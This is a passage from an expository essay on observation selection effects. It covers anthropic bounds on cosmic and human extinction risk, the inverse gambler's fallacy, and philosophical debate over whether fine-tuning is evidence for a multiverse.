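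Bostrom showed, using his example of people with black and white beards, that someone who counts only those who share her result can no longer use that result as evidence. A reference class of only survivors has the same defect, because the result they share is survival. This is a problem even if such a class might seem to be allowed by Bostrom's later version of SSA, which lets Adam and Eve leave their descendants out of theirs.

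The shadow also depends on the planets sharing one rate. If each planet independently had a high or a low risk, 5/14 of all survivors across many planets would live on high-risk ones, and all three rows would again give 35.7%. Rates of asteroid impacts probably differ between planetary systems. Ćirković mentions that the star Tau Ceti may have about ten times as much comet and asteroid material around it as the Sun. The shadow is more plausible for a danger that depends on the laws of nature, which would be the same everywhere.

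Vacuum decay would be such a danger. Empty space would drop to a lower energy state, and a bubble of destruction would spread at the speed of light. For most other cosmic disasters, Tegmark and Bostrom can use evidence that doesn't depend on our survival, such as the fact that none of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole. But we would see the effects of vacuum decay only when they reached us.

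Tegmark and Bostrom therefore use the date of Earth's formation, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If space were sterilised often, few regions would last long enough to produce late planets, and most observers would live on early ones. They take a model of how many habitable planets form at each time *t* and multiply it by e^(−*t*/τ), the probability that a region survives until then, where τ is the average time between sterilising events. The probability of finding ourselves on a planet as late as Earth would be under 5% if τ were below 2.5 billion years, and under 0.1% if τ were below 1.1 billion. They conclude that sterilising events happen at most about once in a billion years.

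This method still relies on survival, because a late planet is one whose region had already lasted 9.1 billion years. Thomas objects that it ignores the time since then. Our region has lasted 13.7 billion years, and using the whole period raises the 5% limit on τ from 2.5 to about 4.5 billion years. In his view, the attempt to avoid a falsely reassuring estimate produced one that is too pessimistic. A defender of SSA could answer that this is the case of many planets with one rate, where we should expect the two approaches to differ.

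### The age of humanity

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, applied this reasoning to humanity. They assumed that natural causes have a constant probability μ of wiping us out in any year, so the probability of surviving for *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). They then asked which values of μ would make our survival so far much less probable than it would be with an annual risk of one in 100 million.

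| Record of survival | Annual risk that makes it 10 times less probable | Annual risk that makes it a million times less probable |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens* | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years, counting fossils from Morocco | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years of the genus *Homo* | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

These figures compare how well different levels of risk predict the record, not how probable each level is. Someone with very strong prior reasons to believe in a high risk could therefore still think it likely, but a factor of a million would outweigh most such reasons.

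Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worried that the record might be biased because a species needs time to develop science before it can study its own past. They tried four models of how long that takes. In the simplest, a species develops science through a single chance step, and the limit of 1 in 14,000 changes by a factor of only about 1.2 however slow the step is. If extinction usually came within 1,000 years, the few species that developed science would have done so in about 1,000 years, so a record of 200,000 years would still be surprising.

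The bias becomes serious only if early science is almost impossible. In the extreme case, every species needs exactly 200,000 years to develop science, so all scientists find that their species has survived at least that long, whatever the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible. If the annual extinction risk were 1 in 10,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be about 1 in 500 million (they give 1 in 200 million). They think it would be overconfident to consider the early arrival of science even less likely than that. They also note that signs of modern behaviour, such as art and advanced tools, appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

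Thomas thinks they didn't need this defence. Their correction takes it as given that humans would become scientists at some point, and asks what our survival until now adds. But surviving long enough to develop science is itself evidence of a low risk. The full evidence is that humans both survived for 200,000 years and developed science within that time. The probability of this evidence is e^(−μ*t*) times the probability of developing science by now, given survival. The second factor doesn't depend on μ, so it cancels just as *qᵏ* does for Jack. So the uncorrected limits hold even if science always takes 200,000 years.

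Other evidence fits these limits and depends less on our own survival. Fossils suggest that a typical mammal species has at most about a 1 in 560,000 chance of going extinct each year, and *Homo erectus* lasted for over 1.7 million years. The fossil record also shows 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. Large supervolcanic eruptions may occur every 17,000 years, which would exceed the limit of 1 in 87,000 a year if each one caused human extinction, but they need not threaten the whole species. Archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived both before and after the Toba eruption.

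The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history, so they don't cover nuclear war. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if only one nuclear war in 1,000 caused extinction, the risk of extinction that year would have been more than four times their most cautious limit for natural causes, 1 in 14,000.

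## Does one rare outcome show that there were many tries?

Survivors can use a long record to estimate an unknown chance, but when the chance is already known, one rare outcome does not by itself show that the record is long. A gambler walks into a casino, sees a stranger roll a double six, and concludes that the stranger has probably been rolling for hours, because double sixes are rare. In 1987 the philosopher Ian Hacking called this mistake the *inverse gambler's fallacy*. In the ordinary gambler's fallacy, a player who has gone a long time without a double six thinks that one is due. Both gamblers overlook that other rolls do not affect this one.

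Hacking thought that some arguments for the existence of many universes rest on the same mistake. Philosophers still disagree about whether he was right.

### Walking in or being called in

Suppose a player rolls a pair of dice either once or 50 times in an evening, and you consider the two equally likely. You happen to walk in just before a roll, and it comes up double six. The probability that this roll is a double six is 1/36 whether it is the only roll or one of 50. The likelihood ratio is 1, so your credence that the player rolls 50 times stays at 1/2.

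Now suppose you wait next door, and a friend calls you in the first time a double six comes up. The probability that she calls you is 1/36 if there is only one roll, and 1 − (35/36)⁵⁰, or about 0.76, if there are 50. Her call is therefore about 27 times as probable in a long session, and your credence that the session was long should rise to 96%. The table shows the average results over 3,600 evenings of each kind.

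| How you come to see a roll | Double sixes seen on one-roll evenings | Double sixes seen on 50-roll evenings | Credence in 50 rolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| You walk in before one roll | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Your friend calls you in | 100 | 2,720 | 96% |

The first row assumes that you were sure to see a roll. If you instead walk past at a random moment, you are more likely to find a game going on during a long session. Your evidence for a long session is then that you found a game at all, so a three and a four would be just as good evidence as a rare roll.

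Bradley (2009), in *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects*, illustrates the difference with an urn. A coin toss decides whether the urn holds one ball or two, and each ball is equally likely to be big or small. If the urn has a hole that only small balls fit through, the probability that a small ball comes out is 1/2 with one ball and 3/4 with two. Seeing a small ball come out should therefore raise your credence that the urn held two balls from 1/2 to 3/5. If the hole is large and a ball comes out at random, the probability that it is small is 1/2 in both cases, so seeing a small ball should leave your credence unchanged.

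Bradley describes another procedure in a note, in which someone draws one ball at random and shows it to you only if it is small. You can't see a big ball, but the probability of seeing a small one is still 1/2 however many balls there are. So seeing a small ball is evidence of many balls only if extra balls give you extra opportunities to see a small one. It isn't enough that you couldn't have seen a big one. Bradley considers this procedure too strange to model how we come to observe our universe, but his main opponent thinks our situation is very like it.

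### How people guess at the past

In *The retrospective gambler's fallacy*, Oppenheimer and Monin (2009) tested whether people make the mistake Hacking described. They asked 108 Stanford students to imagine walking into a room and seeing a man toss a coin five times. Another 80 students imagined passing a man rolling dice in a casino. Each student read about one result and estimated how many times the man had tossed or rolled before.

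| Result the students imagined | Its probability | Average estimate of earlier tosses or rolls |
|---|---|---|
| Five heads in five tosses | 1/32 | 16.2 |
| Three heads and two tails | 5/16 | 8.7 |
| Three sixes on three dice | 1/216 | 34.2 |
| Two sixes on two dice | 1/36 | 10.6 |
| Two sixes and a three on three dice | 1/72 | 3.2 |

The estimates should not have depended on the result. They seem to have depended on how unusual the result looked rather than how improbable it was. Rolling two sixes and a three with three dice is half as probable as rolling two sixes with two dice, but the students who read about the three-dice roll gave much lower estimates.

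In another test at Princeton, 31 people considered both a roll of three sixes and a roll of two, four and five. On average, they guessed that 20.4 rolls had come before the three sixes and 12.7 before the other roll. Half of them avoided the mistake by giving the same answer for both.

Oppenheimer and Monin found a similar pattern with everyday stories. People thought, for example, that a boy who found a fish skeleton on a beach had been there more often than a boy who found shells. This is weaker evidence of a fallacy, because a boy who often visits a beach may know where to look. In daily life we also tend to hear about rare events because somebody thought them worth mentioning. It is then reasonable to infer that there were many earlier tries, as it is for the person whose friend calls her in. The students may have applied a habit that works for anecdotes to a case where they had simply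 walked in.

### From dice to universes

Many physicists think that the universe is *fine-tuned* for life, meaning that life could not exist if certain physical constants or initial conditions had been slightly different. For example, the universe would have collapsed soon after the Big Bang if gravity had been somewhat stronger, and matter would have flown apart too fast for molecules to form if it had been somewhat weaker. Some people take this as evidence for a *multiverse*, a large collection of universes with different constants. If each universe independently has a one-in-a-million chance of permitting life, a single universe will almost certainly be lifeless, but the probability that at least one of 10 million universes permits life is 99.995%.

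Hacking directed his objection at a theory of the physicist John Wheeler, in which universes follow one another in time. In *Fine-tuning and multiple universes*, White (2000) extended it to universes that exist side by side. He calls our universe α (alpha) and supposes that a universe can start in any of *n* equally probable ways, only one of which permits life. The chance that α permits life is then 1/*n*, however many other universes there are. A multiverse makes it more probable that *some* universe permits life, but not that α does.

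We know that α permits life, so we also know that some universe does. White argues that we can't set aside the more specific fact and reason from the weaker one. Suppose he feels sick, and someone suggests that Adam got drunk last night. Adam's drinking would make it more likely that somebody in the room feels sick, but it wouldn't explain why White does.

The choice between "this" and "some" also matters when estimating how often life arises. Suppose there are a trillion planets, and life arises either on one in ten of them or on one in a million. If the evidence is that life arose on this particular planet, it favours the higher rate by a factor of 100,000. If the evidence is only that life arose somewhere, it favours neither rate, because both make that practically certain. *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (Bostrom, 2000) takes the second view, for the same reason that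 its telepathic survey of intelligent species is uninformative. Even on that view, the evidence would count against a rate so low that life would probably have arisen nowhere.

### Could you have existed in another universe?

In 1988, John Leslie and P. J. McGrath separately replied to Hacking that he had ignored a selection effect, since nobody could have observed a universe without life. In McGrath's example, Jane goes to sleep while an unknown number of players each roll a pair of dice once. Someone will wake her only if a player rolls a double six. When she wakes, she can rightly infer that there were probably several players, because each extra player made her more likely to wake.

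White answers with a different Jane, who is one of an unknown number of sleepers. Each has her own partner and wakes only if that partner rolls a double six. This Jane can't observe any other result either, but her probability of waking is 1/36 however many sleepers there are. White thinks we resemble her, because if a different universe had permitted life, other people would have lived in it. For McGrath's example to fit, we would have to be something like spirits waiting for a habitable universe to enter, similar to the souls in Aaronson's warehouse.

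Bradley disagrees because he thinks we could have existed in another universe. Perhaps our existence requires a certain kind of planet and history, or the particular matter in our brains. Whatever it requires, another universe might have supplied it, so more universes would give us more chances to exist. White points out that a universe exactly like ours could contain people just like us who were not us. Bradley accepts this, but replies that he needs only the conditions for our existence to have been possible elsewhere.

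He also argues that the multiverse gains support even if you could have existed only in α. Imagine a million people, each paired with one possible roll of the dice. If there is only one roll, researchers take only the person paired with it to their laboratory. If there are a million rolls, they take everyone. Each person in the laboratory then sleeps, and wakes only if her own roll is a double six. If you wake there, you should strongly favour a million rolls over one, because you were certain to be taken to the laboratory if there were a million rolls and had only a one-in-a-million chance if there was one.

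The double six adds nothing to this evidence, because its probability was 1/36 either way. Bradley accepts the parallel conclusion that α's existence supports the multiverse here and that its permitting life adds no support. This is therefore no longer an argument from fine-tuning. It also assumes that the actual universes came from a list of possible ones that included α, which is as hard to establish as the idea that people come from a stock of possible people.

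Goff, in *Is Fine-Tuning Evidence for a Multiverse?*, defends White with a case in which Jane doesn't exist before the roll. A doctor rolled dice to decide whether to fertilise the egg she grew from, and went ahead only because they came up double six. No number of other doctors doing the same with other eggs could have made a double six more likely for hers. Jane's existence would be evidence of many rolls if this doctor had been willing to keep rolling for the same egg, but that case would correspond to one universe having many attempts at the right constants.

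But the egg, like the frozen embryos discussed earlier, existed before the roll. The comparison therefore works only if our universe could have had different constants. Some of White's critics, beginning with Rodney Holder in 2002, deny this. If α couldn't have been α with different constants, then anything that makes its constants more likely to occur somewhere may also make α more likely to exist. Goff replies that defenders of the best-known physical version of the multiverse can't make this objection. In that version, space keeps expanding and producing new universes, and string theory allows their constants to vary. Goff argues that in such a multiverse, our universe could have had different constants.

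### What does "this universe" refer to?

Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2021), in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, question White's step from chance to credence. Suppose there is either one universe, with "Universe One" stamped on the outside, or two, stamped "Universe One" and "Universe Two". Roger lives in Universe One but can't see the label, and he calls his universe α. The chance that Universe One contains life is 1/*n*. But Roger doesn't know that α is Universe One, so it doesn't follow that his starting credence in "α contains life" should be 1/*n*. The same problem arose with "Topper", Suzy's name for the side of a coin that would land face up.

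Isaacs and colleagues therefore take the evidence to be "I am in a universe that contains life". They compare one universe with four. Each universe has a 1/10 chance of containing a single observer, who sees one of four equally likely colours. You see black. The table shows how much this multiplies the odds on four universes. For comparison, it also includes a version in which every universe is certain to have an observer.

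| Rule | Every universe has an observer | Each has a 1/10 chance of an observer |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | 4 | 4 |
| SSA | 1 | 3.44 |
| Counting only that somebody sees black | 2.73 | 3.85 |

The last row resembles Neal's method of conditioning on the fact that somebody has one's evidence, but the evidence here is much less detailed.

All three rules favour four universes when life is improbable, but under SIA the support is just as strong when life is certain. White had noticed that fine-tuning doesn't strengthen SIA's case for many universes, and he thought fine-tuning would weaken it. Isaacs and colleagues correct the second point. Making life rarer reduces the expected number of observers by the same proportion whether there is one universe or four, so the ratio stays the same.

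Under SSA, the support comes entirely from the possibility that nobody exists. The probability that at least one observer exists is 0.1 if there is one universe and about 0.34 if there are four. One therefore has to treat the existence of observers as evidence, as the prisoner treats his survival. Coleman (2012), in *Cosmic Fine Tuning and the Multiverse Hypothesis*, instead uses SSA to compare a cosmos whose constants permit life everywhere with one whose constants vary and permit life only in some places. Observers are certain to find themselves in a habitable place on both hypotheses, so his evidence favours neither. He prefers varied constants because he assumes beforehand that uniform, life-permitting ones are very improbable.

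Reasoning from "somebody has this evidence" is dangerous. Isaacs and colleagues imagine reading a random-looking book from the library in Jorge Luis Borges's story, which holds every possible 410-page book. Suppose your initial credence in a multiverse of 10¹⁰⁰ universes is one in a million. It is almost 10¹⁰⁰ times more probable that somebody somewhere reads that exact book if the multiverse exists than if there is only one universe. If your only evidence were that somebody reads it, your credence in the multiverse should rise to nearly 1, though the book has nothing to do with physics. Under SIA the book's content doesn't matter, but the multiverse still gains a factor of 10¹⁰⁰. SSA avoids this result because a multiverse also contains far more people reading other books.

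### Can any rule agree with White?

Isaacs and colleagues also prove that it is hard to find a rule that gives the multiverse no support. Suppose again that each universe has an independent 1/10 chance of containing life. If there is one universe, the probability that exactly one is inhabited is 0.1. If there are two, it is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. They assume that an extra empty universe makes no difference to anyone's evidence, and that a person can be sure that at least one observer exists. Her odds on two universes must then rise by a factor of at least 0.18 ÷ 0.1 = 1.8.

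The proof works the same way for any number of universes below 1 divided by the chance of life. For larger numbers, it must also assume that the evidence wouldn't favour a single universe if every universe contained life. Isaacs and colleagues don't think this assumption is true in general. Under SSA, for example, it fails if our universe has surprisingly few inhabitants.

Schwarz, in *The tyranny of the objective*, objects to the starting credences in this argument. Suppose that before considering any evidence, you allow that you might be in an empty universe. If there are two universes and only one is inhabited, an even split gives you a 1/2 probability of being in the inhabited one. With two universes, the probability that yours is inhabited is then 0.18 ÷ 2 (from the case where only one is inhabited) plus 0.01 (from the case where both are), which is 0.1. This is the same as for a single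 universe, which is White's answer. If you instead allow only for inhabited locations, a universe that exists alone is certain to be inhabited, so 0.1 is the wrong starting probability.

Isaacs and colleagues avoid both results by including an empty location only in worlds with no life. Schwarz finds this restriction implausible. Allowing for empty locations in worlds with life too makes you like the visitor who happens to walk in before a roll. Anyone who treats her own existence as evidence has to consider some possibility in which she doesn't exist, odd as it is to give any credence to being at an empty location. It is unclear why that possibility should be limited to lifeless worlds.

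*Fine Tuning Indexical Evidence* defends White in another way, by taking the existence of our universe as background knowledge. A separate coin toss determines whether each of two rooms exists. Every room that exists has one sleeper, who wakes only if her own dice come up double six. The probability that both rooms exist is 1/4. Given that *this* room exists, it is 1/2, since the other room depends on its own coin. Waking leaves it at 1/2, because the sleeper's dice don't depend on the other room. On this account, the existence of our universe may support a multiverse, but its suitability for life adds no further support.

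This result depends on starting from "this room exists". Under SSA, a sleeper who was sure to wake should have a credence of 1/3 that there are two rooms, while one who wakes only on a double six should have a credence of 71/143, or 49.7%. Needing a double six to wake therefore raises her credence from 1/3 if her background knowledge is only that some room exists, but lowers it slightly if she starts from "this room exists", which gives a credence of 1/2.

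### One history or many?

In *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?*, Baxter (2026) applies similar reasoning to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome occurs on some branch of reality. Baxter argues that if life arises in very few possible histories, its existence supports the view that many histories are real, because a single real history would probably be lifeless.

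Baxter deliberately takes his evidence to be that some history contains life, not that this one does, but he doesn't discuss White's objection that we know something more specific. He compares life to a royal flush, which belongs to a rare class of hands, and contrasts it with an exact order of the cards, which is as improbable as any other order. This contrast doesn't help if the evidence is that something happened somewhere. A royal flush in the top five cards is about 510,000 times as likely to turn up at least once in a million shuffles as in one. An exact order of the whole pack is a million times as likely, so it would be better evidence for many shuffles.

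Baxter recognises a related problem. Branches have different weights, which serve as probabilities in ordinary quantum predictions. If the mere existence of a low-weight branch counted as success, any improbable laboratory result would support the many-worlds interpretation. He replies that observers can use the weights to predict what they will see, but the weights don't settle why there are observers at all. This distinction is reasonable, and SSA implies a similar one, since somebody sees a result however an experiment turns out, whereas nobody sees a lifeless history. But his conclusion then depends on treating the existence of observers as evidence, as he acknowledges.

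The argument also depends on how rare life is and why. One universe with enough planets might provide all the tries that life needs. If life is rare because few sets of physical constants permit it, ordinary quantum branching doesn't provide the tries needed, because the branches share the same constants. Baxter suggests that our failure to find other life counts somewhat against the view that life is common. If life arises independently an average of 0.01 times per history, 99.5% of the histories with life contain only one origin of it. That percentage is the same whether one history is real or many, so the fact that we are apparently alone doesn't directly favour either view.

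### If you can't decide who is right

Saad argues in *Fine-Tuning Should Make Us More Confident that Other Universes Exist* that uncertainty about White's objection is itself a reason to become more confident in a multiverse. In his model, one fair coin determines whether one person or two people each roll a pair of dice. A second fair coin determines whether you wake only if your assigned roller gets a double six, like Jane in White's example, or if any roller gets one, like Jane in McGrath's. You wake without knowing how either coin landed.

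With one roller, the probability of waking is 1/36, or 2.8%. With two, it is 1/36 under White's rule and 71/1,296 under McGrath's. If you think the two rules equally likely, the average is 4.1%, and your credence in two rollers should rise from 1/2 to about 60%. Someone who thought White's rule 90% likely would still raise hers, but only to about 52%.

Saad's argument shows only that a person who isn't certain White is right should take the evidence as some support for a multiverse, not that White is wrong. It works only if the evidence is neutral on White's side. If the person also takes seriously views on which the evidence counts against a multiverse, as it does slightly under SSA in the two-room case once "this room exists" is background knowledge, the average across views could favor a multiverse or count against it.
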